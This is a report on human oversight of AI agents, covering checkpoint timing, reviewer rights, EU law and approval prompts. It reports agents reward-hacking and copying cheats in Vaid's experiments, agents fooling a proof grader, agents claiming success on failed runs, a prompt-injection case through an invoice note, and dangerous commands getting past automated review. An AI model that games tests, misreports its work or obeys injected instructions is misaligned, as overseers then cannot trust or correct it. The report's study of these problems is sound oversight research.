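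Zhou and colleagues used this pattern to build a model for choosing checkpoints. It uses dynamic programming, as the factory planners did, but minimises task time instead of monetary cost. Each check takes time, but a longer gap between checks leaves more steps to search and redo if something is wrong. For example, if an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, a ten-step run has a 40% chance of containing an error. A check after step five would find an error 23% of the time, and the user would have five steps to search instead of ten. The spacing of the checks depends on the agent's reliability at each step and the time the user needs to inspect it.

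They then tested the model's schedule on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and the cooking game. Every participant tried both the intermediate checks and a single check at the end. Participants finished the tasks 13.54% faster with intermediate checks, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. No group checked every step, so the experiment shows that some intermediate checks are better than none, but not how many would be too many.

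He and colleagues found no consistent benefit from involving people before the end. Their results probably differ from Zhou and colleagues' because the faults were harder to see. Zhou and colleagues assume that a person who checks a step can tell whether it is right. Their simulated agents made mistakes such as taking a tomato instead of an onion, or failing to replace an out-of-stock item. In He and colleagues' currency task, the plan mentioned both transactions and read well. Checking earlier saves time if the person can recognise the fault, but won't help much otherwise.

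*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes the same difficulty with silent defects, which produce no error message. Its 36 participants ran tests and inspected outputs but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. The eight zeros in topic T10 are a defect of this kind. A reviewer who opened that run halfway through and looked for crashes would have found none. The useful check was whether the methods gave different results, and someone had to think of doing it.

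Developers say they want checks at intermediate points. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 users of coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. The most common worry among respondents, shared by 13 of the 21, was subtle bugs that get through review. The survey is small, and it measures developers' preferences, which may differ from what would catch those bugs.

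The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) differed in when and how closely they oversaw agents, depending on the task and the situation. One said that following an agent's reasoning too closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than a user who benefits from it. Another often approved requests without much thought when in a hurry.

Such hurried approvals are a problem for systems that learn when to ask for approval. Hedwig, the coding agent that Shukla and colleagues built after their survey, asks less often about the kinds of change that a developer has regularly approved. They tested it on 11 file operations with a simulated cautious developer. It paused at all four changes that an AI judge had marked for human review, and at two others. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent given the same preferences as written rules, paused at only two of the four.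 With a simulated permissive developer, Hedwig made four pauses that the judge rated unnecessary. Real developers would provide messier data, and if they approve changes without reading them, the system will learn to show them fewer.

Another option is to call for help when a run shows signs of trouble. *CURA* (2026) describes an alarm for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The alarm adds up signals such as unusual effort and the content of the agent's reasoning, and goes off when the total crosses a threshold. When the alarm brought in a stronger AI model, the combined system recovered 23 of 70 failed runs, and the stronger model had to look at only 38 runs. No people took part, so the test doesn't show how well a person would do in the stronger model's place. It does show that waiting for the agent to report a problem is a poor policy, because the agent claimed success at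 the end of 64 of 71 failed runs and reported failure in none.

### Correcting a mistake that other agents have seen

A late check has a further disadvantage when agents share their work, because rejecting a faulty item does not stop other agents from copying it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one wrong test, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Even so, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

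Vaid then varied what happened to the cheat after it appeared in the record. In one experiment, a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer read each submission and let through only 1 of 172 cheats. But the method remained visible to other agents, and 59 of the 172 who then saw the cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, went on to cheat themselves.

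The timing of a warning mattered a lot. When an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, and the record did not say whether the cheat had been accepted, 20% of agents cheated. If the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. A second warning reduced cheating further. In a team with one cheater and no record of whether the cheat had been accepted, the number of agents who cheated fell from 61 of 80 without a warning to 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

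Something similar happened outside Vaid's experiments, among Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, an agent found that it could trick the automatic grader by redefining the symbols in a theorem. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents came across the fraudulent ones while looking for good techniques. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

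Vaid's reviewers and workers were all AI agents, and most of the experiments used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The tasks were also unusual because they had no honest way to pass, so an agent that saw a rejected cheat had no better method to copy. Ordinary mistakes, such as the assumption about renewal dates in the deletion pipeline, may spread less readily than cheats, or more readily if no rule forbids them.

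These results suggest that someone who finds a fault late may need to fix its cause as well as reject the item. When the record included a note that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86% to 44% for one model, but only from 95% to 81% for gpt-5.6-luna. Starting again with a fresh agent may also help. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents that continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In the deletion pipeline, a reviewer who blocks the release should therefore also correct the plan and the test customers, and check whether other agents have reused the query. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether deleting a rejected cheat from the shared record would stop it from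 spreading.

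## The rights, information and authority a reviewer needs

A reviewer who blocks the faulty deletion and wants to correct the plan that led to it needs permission to edit the plan, access to the test customers and time to look at both. If her screen offers only "approve" and "reject", she can stop one release but can't correct the plan.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively. Causal power means she can change what the system does or what results from it. Epistemic access means she knows enough to see a risk coming and choose an action that would avert it. Self-control means she can decide on an action and carry it through, which is hard when she is exhausted or the job is so dull that her mind wanders. Fitting intentions means she wants to reduce the risk.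 For example, a racist who oversees a university admissions system might meet the other three conditions but use the position to do harm.

On this account, someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, so a reviewer is effective when she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. By the same reasoning, a company can't fairly blame a reviewer for a deletion if it never let her see which accounts the code would delete.

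Sterz and colleagues drew the conditions from philosophy, law and psychology but did not test them. The conditions are partly true by definition, because "sufficient" knowledge means as much as the person needs to avert the risk. They are most useful for working out why a particular arrangement fails.

### Five rights

The conditions are abstract, but a company can turn them into a list of things that every reviewer is entitled to do.

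1. **See the inputs, intermediate results and logs.** A reviewer who sees only the last stage's output can't distinguish a sound result from one built on a false figure, as happened with the financial reports in Singh and Pawar's experiment. She doesn't have to read everything. Sterz and colleagues suggest tools that select the outputs most in need of review, but she should be able to open the rest.
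2. **Obtain evidence that doesn't come from the system's own account.** Failed agents often report success, so a reviewer who relies on their summaries will approve failed work. Seeing the system's answer first also draws people's attention to information that agrees with it. Sterz and colleagues suggest letting reviewers form their own view before they see the output. In the deletion pipeline, the reviewer could count the lifetime subscribers herself and compare the number before and after a trial run.
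3. **Take the time needed.** With a few seconds to respond to a warning, a reviewer may not understand it. If the option to override disappears quickly enough, she can't use it even when she does understand.
4. **Edit, reject, escalate and halt.** A reviewer who can reject but not edit may get the same mistake back. Without a way to escalate, she has to rule on things she doesn't understand, and without a way to halt, she can stop one bad item while the system produces more. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores her objections by default.
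5. **Use these powers without penalty.** A reviewer who has to file a report after every override may let a bad output through because she can't explain her doubts well enough. Productivity targets that reward quick acceptance have a similar effect.

Some accountability is useful because people who expect to justify their decisions may pay more attention. But it causes problems when reviewers have to justify only their objections. A company could correct this by also asking them to explain a random sample of their approvals.

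A company can encourage fitting intentions by not giving people conflicting duties, though it can't grant such intentions as a right. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also prevent unfairness by the AI system that ranks them. These duties conflict if the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops and research on work, adds that motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely, although designers can't prevent bad ones.

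### Three layers in a hiring system

One person rarely has the time or knowledge to use all of these rights well, so Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. People in the real-time layer watch individual outputs and can correct or stop them before they do harm. People in the systemic layer look at results across many cases and can retrain or redesign the system. People in the compliance layer check that the system meets legal and contractual duties and can require changes.

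One of their worked examples is an AI system that assesses job applicants. Applicants record video answers to interview questions. A transcription module turns the answers into text, and an evaluation module, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, scores each person's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor audio causes transcription errors, which get worse if the applicant's first language is not English. The evaluation module works from the transcript, so it can give a good answer a low score if the transcript is bad.

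The hiring manager oversees the system in real time. A tool warns her about poor audio and a high word error rate, and she can ignore the score and assess the applicant herself. But a score of 55% looks the same whether the answer was weak or the transcript was garbled. The warning may also be wrong, because measuring word errors properly requires a correct transcript for comparison, and a new interview doesn't have one. Playing a minute of the recording while reading the transcript would give her independent evidence of the transcript's accuracy.

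A technician in the systemic layer watches a dashboard of performance and fairness measures. He can see that scores have fallen for one group of applicants, which the manager could not learn from individual cases. The dashboard doesn't show why they fell. To find out, he could have someone correct a sample of transcripts by hand and run the evaluation module on them again. If the scores rise, the transcription module is at least part of the cause.

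A compliance officer judges whether the problems the manager and technician report amount to unfair treatment, and suggests solutions. All three share their reports with one another, so a manager's complaint about one transcript can prompt the technician to look for a pattern.

Gaube and colleagues wrote this example to illustrate their framework, and no company tested it. They note that the manager could still miss bad scores because she has many applicants and little time. By writing out the roles, they also found a risk that two official overseers would each leave a problem to the other. They think real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, in which case companies might have to build in guardrails before deployment.

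### Who should be able to halt the system

In the hiring example, the manager can only ignore a score, while the technician and the compliance officer can stop the evaluation module. If the manager finds ten garbled transcripts in a morning, she can protect those ten applicants by ignoring their scores, but any colleagues who use the same module will keep receiving bad scores until someone in another layer acts.

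Gaube and colleagues divide the power differently in their example of air traffic control, where AI tools predict flight paths and collisions. Both the controllers who use the tools and their supervisors can disable one that malfunctions. A controller who distrusts a prediction can't wait for a technician, because aircraft can't be paused in flight.

The main reason to give users the right to halt the system is that they often see a problem first and know the case best. But users usually have a stake in keeping the work moving. The hiring manager answers to her group leader for filling posts quickly, and she can't tell from a few cases whether the whole system is at fault. A separate overseer sees more cases and has less reason to hurry, but finds out about problems later and may not know what a halt would disrupt.

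Giving both users and a separate overseer the right to intervene brings back the risk that each waits for the other. Gaube and colleagues list unclear responsibilities between controllers and supervisors as one way oversight could fail. A company can reduce this risk by giving the two roles different powers. For example, any user who distrusts a stage could pause it for everyone, as long as she reports the pause at once. The overseer could also stop the system, and only the overseer could restart it.

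That arrangement makes sense where pauses do little harm. A mistaken pause might delay some interviews by a day or a software release by an afternoon, while a missed fault could mean that people lose jobs or have their records deleted. Where stopping is itself dangerous, the company has to work out how to stop safely before it decides who may do so.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, requires some of these rights for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or determines access to credit. The interview system would very likely count as high-risk, but the deletion pipeline probably would not.

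Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to carry out. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists five abilities that overseers must have "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies these abilities to the hiring system.

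| Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | Example in the hiring system |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour | Know that poor audio lowers scores, and spot when it does |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a precise-looking score can sway her judgment |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know what a 55% fit means and what the module based it on |
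| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Ignore the score and assess the applicant herself |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Stop the evaluation module without losing applications |

Sterz and colleagues criticise the list for mixing a specific device, the stop button, with broad aims such as understanding the system's limits. They also find it odd that (b) singles out automation bias, when tiredness, motivation and other biases matter too. A reviewer who knows about automation bias can still be subject to it.

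The list has several gaps compared with the five rights. It doesn't mention the system's inputs, as Sterz and colleagues point out, yet the hiring manager needs the recording to find a transcription error. It also doesn't mention time or protection from penalties. Article 26(2) covers some of this by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An overseer who needs her manager's permission for every override would have little of the authority the article requires.

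Article 14(5) adds a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces on camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Recital 73, an explanatory passage of the Act, allows the two to come from different organisations and one of them to be the system's operator. The rule doesn't require them to use different evidence, so two people comparing the same blurred image with the same photograph may well make the same mistake.

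The two-person rule also has a large exception. It doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these areas, a false match could lead to an arrest or deportation.

As of December 2026, the rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law adopted in July, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

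One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. Companies that follow the official standards are presumed to comply with the law, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The amending law also softened a separate duty on staff training. Companies must take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about it.

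### Human involvement under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and it gives rights to the person affected by a decision. Article 22 gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company that rejected applicants purely on their interview scores would probably fall under this rule. If a hiring manager makes the decision, the rule might not apply, depending on how much she really contributes to the decision.

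*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021), a survey of 41 policies on human oversight, describes two regulators that expected reviewers to have the competence and authority to override the system, and to weigh its recommendation alongside all the other relevant information. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU data protection authorities, wrote in 2018 that oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The UK Information Commissioner's Office wrote in 2020 that a decision still falls under Article 22 of the GDPR if a human only rubber-stamps it.

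This is close to what Article 26 of the AI Act requires, but the GDPR test is whether a person had a real part in the decision, while the AI Act test is whether the provider and the deployer equipped that person to oversee the system.

Green reports that both regulators also treated very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that a decision is really automated. The agreement rate is a poor measure on its own. If 5% of a system's outputs are wrong, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 95% of the time, the same rate as someone who rejects every twentieth item without looking. An auditor would learn more by checking which items the reviewer rejected.

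### The power to intervene and its effect

A reviewer with every legal power can still make the results worse. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer reverses 30 of the wrong decisions, but also 70 of the 950 right ones. There are now 90 wrong decisions, the 20 she missed and the 70 she introduced.

With *f* for the fault rate, *c* for the catch rate and *a* for the false alarm rate, reversing decisions reduces the number of errors only if

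*f* × *c* > (1 − *f*) × *a*.

This reviewer catches 60% of the errors, so she does more good than harm only if she reverses fewer than 30 sound decisions, or about 3% of them. This gets harder as the system becomes more accurate. If it made only 10 errors, she would catch 6 at the same rate and could reverse at most 5 sound decisions. The calculation assumes that all errors do equal harm and that she reverses decisions outright, though she could instead ask for a second opinion on the ones she doubts.

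*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) predicts that tests under the AI Act will range from simple checklists to costly experiments. An inspector using a checklist could confirm that this reviewer has an override button and knows how to use it, but would not discover that she had nearly doubled the number of errors.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

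Green argues that governments have generally assumed human oversight works. Of the 41 policies in his survey, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He finds little evidence that any of these approaches protects people. Restrictions on solely automated decisions are easy to avoid by adding a superficial human step. Most of the studies he cites found that reviewers with discretion were poor at judging when an algorithm was wrong. Explanations of the algorithm's output often failed to help, and sometimes made people trust wrong advice more.

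Green concludes that oversight rules can make things worse by making flawed algorithms seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, in sentencing. The court knew of concerns about errors and bias, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that such a tool can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so it has no use if it must not change any.

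Oversight rules can also shift blame from the people who provide a system to the people who use it. Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The technology companies blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies mainly responsible because they chose to use the system. Sterz and colleagues' account allows for shared responsibility, so the officers could be at fault for not checking the match, and the people who gave them the tool could still be responsible too.

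Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to assume human oversight doesn't work until it had evidence that it does. The agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all, taking account of how reliable the algorithm is and how much the decision depends on individual circumstances. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the agency would test how people work with the algorithm, starting with laypeople in a laboratory and moving on to the staff who would use it. It would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the system before its launch. Monitoring would continue afterwards, because staff may use a tool differently over time.

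This would be slow and expensive, and Green proposes it only for high-stakes government decisions. Most of his evidence concerns people who receive a prediction or recommendation, such as a risk score. An engineer who reads a plan and can run her own queries has a different task, and may do better or worse than they do. It still makes sense to require evidence before deployment in her case, because her employer has no better grounds for assuming that she will catch the faults.

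Sterz and colleagues object to dismissing human oversight altogether and cite cases in which people found a system's errors. Green himself describes such a case, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. He doesn't propose removing people either. He criticizes human judgment at the moment of a decision, so his criticism mostly doesn't apply to the technician who looks for patterns across hundreds of applicants.

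Another argument for human review is that it gives people somewhere to appeal and someone who must answer for the decision, even if it catches few errors before anyone appeals. An appeal can also bring in new information. A rejected applicant who reads her interview transcript can point out that it doesn't match what she said, and a reviewer can check this against the recording, which is much easier than judging from a score alone whether the score is too low.

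Green's survey includes 12 laws and bills that let people request this kind of review after an automated decision. He objects that many people don't know about the right or can't afford to use it, and that the remedy may come after the harm. He also doubts that reviewers will correct the decisions that need it. To meet some of these objections, an employer could send every rejected applicant the transcript with a simple way to challenge it, and have the technician check for a wider fault whenever a challenge succeeds.

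## Approving actions one at a time

People who work with AI agents mostly use their right to reject an action through approval prompts. When an agent proposes an action that needs approval, such as running a command or sending a file, the software holds it until the person clicks "allow" or "deny". If the person denies it, the agent tries something else or stops. One person may have to answer hundreds of these prompts a day.

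### What a reviewer has to know

To answer well, she needs to see the proposed action, remember what she ruled out at the start, and know what earlier steps did to whatever the agent now wants to use. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, but an ordinary prompt doesn't show that the file contains the raw rows.

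Sometimes even the full text of a command doesn't show what it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean", which programmers use to clear out temporary files. A build file in the project determines what the command deletes. It can remove only temporary files in one project and the source code and its whole history in another, but the approval prompt looks the same in both. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that uninformative prompts of this kind contributed to 31 of them. In 80 of the reports, users had switched on automatic approval because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session.

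### A dangerous command among routine ones

The most direct evidence on how often people catch a bad action comes from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude Code. It describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode, in which an AI model reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

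Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Some of the drop may reflect differences between testers, since a tester who rushes through the prompts reaches the fiftieth sooner.

Anthropic also published two counts needed to calculate what a person adds to the automated check. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and the tester refused 6 that auto mode allowed. So both caught 143 − 6 = 137 commands, and both missed 1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6 = 110.

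| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and auto mode caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode caught alone. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or 5%. At their usual rate they would have caught about 16, so the two checks tend to miss the same commands, and multiplying their miss rates would overstate how many they catch together.

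These figures come from testers who had nothing at stake, since the code wasn't theirs and clicking "allow" risked none of their own data. Developers working on their own company's systems might well read more carefully, though nobody knows by how much. Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the product that won the comparison. The experiment measured only catch rates, so it doesn't show how many sound commands either side would have stopped.

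The software developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that automated review is better than constantly asking people for approval. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation. He worries most about attacks that look like normal work. For instance, a software package might come with instructions to run a helper program before its tests, and the helper might steal the user's data. Willison can't see how any version of auto mode would stop that.

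Wu, Chen and colleagues tested something similar with 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Under Claude Code's auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% for an agent with no approval step. Other companies' models served as both the agent and the automated reviewer, so this isn't quite the product that Anthropic sells. The agent with no approval step also ran in different software. Still, the gap between 89% and this result is plausible, because the testers' prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, whereas here the danger was in a file that the command would run. A person reading the same command would probably do no better.

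### How people answer prompts in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. Like a high agreement rate, a high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness by itself, since most commands are safe. The ways users avoid the prompts are more informative. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, often one so broad that it allows nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off altogether.

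By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are clearly reading the plans, or at least forming an opinion. But they may reject a safe plan because they want a different design, so the 39% isn't a catch rate either.

Anthropic also had an AI model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. Among auto mode sessions, the figure was 2.4%. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so the manual group may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also don't apply to ordinary sessions, which would contain far less harm than flagged ones.

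Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This is hard to reconcile with a 13.6% catch rate unless someone facing a single production change reads it differently from a tester on her fiftieth prompt. That seems likely, but the experiment didn't test it.

Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes don't seem much more careful when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 64 (61%) said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers it was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The share of developers who often approved a given type of action without close review ranged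 from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, against 43% of the rest), even after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how much each developer used agents. Developers who inspected "diffs", line-by-line displays of what has changed, were less likely to approve four of the seven action types without close review, including destructive commands. These answers are self-reports, and approving a familiar, low-risk command without close review can be reasonable. Still, a manager can't assume that a developer who reviews code thoroughly is also thorough with approval prompts.

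*Let the Agent Do It?* also reports how 107 practitioners said they handle permission requests. Just under half (47.7%) said they read them carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers probably overstate how careful people are. But most respondents (76.6%) said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

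### Warnings in browsers and hospitals

Computer security researchers encountered this problem long before AI agents. Studies cited by Hossain and colleagues found that few people read or understood Android permission screens, and that people habitually accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. People also pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. But design makes a difference. Browser warnings varied a lot in how well they worked, and a 2015 brain-imaging study found less habituation when a warning's appearance kept changing.

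Better data come from hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about problems such as drug interactions and lets them override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found override rates from 46% to 96%. Even when the the alerts concerned very severe interactions, prescribers at one large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 between 2019 and 2021, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*.

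Many of those overrides were correct. Pharmacists at the same hospital who reviewed overrides made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the primary care providers who overrode most often, and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. Across the 23 studies in the review, the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29% to 100%. A doctor who dismisses alerts without reading them will therefore usually be right, as will a developer who approves every prompt. Neither gets much feedback that would break the habit until a mistake causes harm.

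People seem to stop responding to alerts when there are many of them and they are repetitive. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians, who typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year about matters such as vaccines and screening, and accepted about a fifth of them. For each additional reminder per patient visit, the likelihood of accepting any given reminder fell by 30%. It fell by another 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share that repeated an earlier reminder for the same patient. But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over the following months, so clinicians don't necessarily respond less to an alert as it gets older. The researchers compared clinicians rather than running an experiment, and they measured acceptance over months,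 so their results don't contradict the fall that Anthropic saw within a single session.

### Asking less often

If people get too many approval prompts, the system can show fewer, but choosing which to drop is hard. A rule such as "always allow Python" removes many prompts, but Python can do almost anything, so the rule also removes prompts for dangerous actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) criticises "always allow" rules for silently widening what the agent can do. Confining the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off area where it can act without asking, limits the damage it can do, provided that the sandbox is configured correctly.

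Another idea is to let people write their own rules in plain language. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

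- People who approved every action blocked 60% of the seven.
- A second group saw only ten prompts, because an AI model had let through eight actions that the task required. They blocked 54%.
- The third group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, each set to "allow", "ask" or "never". They saw about 11 prompts on average and blocked 40%.

The rules did badly because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then said yes when the assistant asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, users had personally approved 133. "Never" was the best rule for private data, since the task didn't require any, but only 10 of 35 people chose it.

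The second group saw eight fewer harmless prompts but caught no more of the bad ones. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't rule out that cutting hundreds would help. Some of the "overreach" was mild. Most people were happy for the assistant to phone the airport and confirm a flight, which is hard to call a failure of oversight. Yan also added participants to the third group after random assignment had ended, though the result was similar without them.

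### Showing what an action will do

Improving approval prompts can help more than showing them less often. Hossain and colleagues gave each of 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt and asked them to judge 12 requests, half of which were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
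| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the overall effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last version states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The reviewer still has to notice that this breaks her own rule. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The further gain from summarizing them could be due to chance, because each group had only 20 people. The summary made no difference when the fault depended on a chain of several earlier steps.

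Half the requests these volunteers saw were unsafe, so they had good reason to stay alert. Suppose only one prompt in 1,000 were unsafe, and a reviewer using the best version of the prompt behaved exactly as the volunteers did. Over 1,000 prompts, she would have about a 76% chance of stopping the one bad action, but she would also refuse about 142 sound ones and spend more than nine hours reading. In practice she would speed up and approve more, which explains the 97% approval rate. A detailed prompt is therefore worth using only for the few actions that justify half a minute of review.

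A clearer display may also make people overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested new ways of displaying an agent's record of its actions. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, the interface that helped people find errors faster also raised their false confidence.

When a command's text doesn't reveal its effect, software can run the command to find out. Wu, Chen and colleagues built a system called Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the project with no network connection, lists what changed, and passes the list to an AI reviewer. If the reviewer blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. Caper reduced harm to 7.8% of the 102 tasks with hidden damage and blocked only 1.0% of a matching set of harmless tasks. Without the list, the same reviewer let through harm in 17.6% of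 cases and blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks, because it had no way to tell harmful tasks from harmless ones.

No people took part in the tests, but a list of effects should help a human reader too. In one test, a user asked for a routine database update, and the command also deleted three tables. The list showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. In the deletion pipeline, a similar prompt could tell the developer how many records would be deleted. The method can't safely preview an email or a payment, because these take effect outside the copy as soon as they are sent.

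### Approving the whole plan

Some systems ask for approval of a plan once, before the work starts. This replaces many prompts with a single decision, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people take that decision seriously. However, rates differ between products. *Waypoint* (2026) cites the coding system HULA, where engineers approved 82% of the plans, and notes that approval doesn't show how carefully anyone read them. A list of steps also doesn't show the reviewer which steps rest on a guess about the existing code. Participants in He and colleagues' study often trusted flawed plans.

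Reviewing a plan can reveal a misunderstanding, such as the belief that only closed accounts lack a renewal date, but a bad command is harder to catch at this stage because the agent usually hasn't written it yet. "Clear old build files" looks sensible in a plan even if the build file in question will wipe out the source code. Approving the plan can therefore replace prompts for its routine steps, but an irreversible step still needs its own check when the agent reaches it.

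### Sorting by stakes and hard limits

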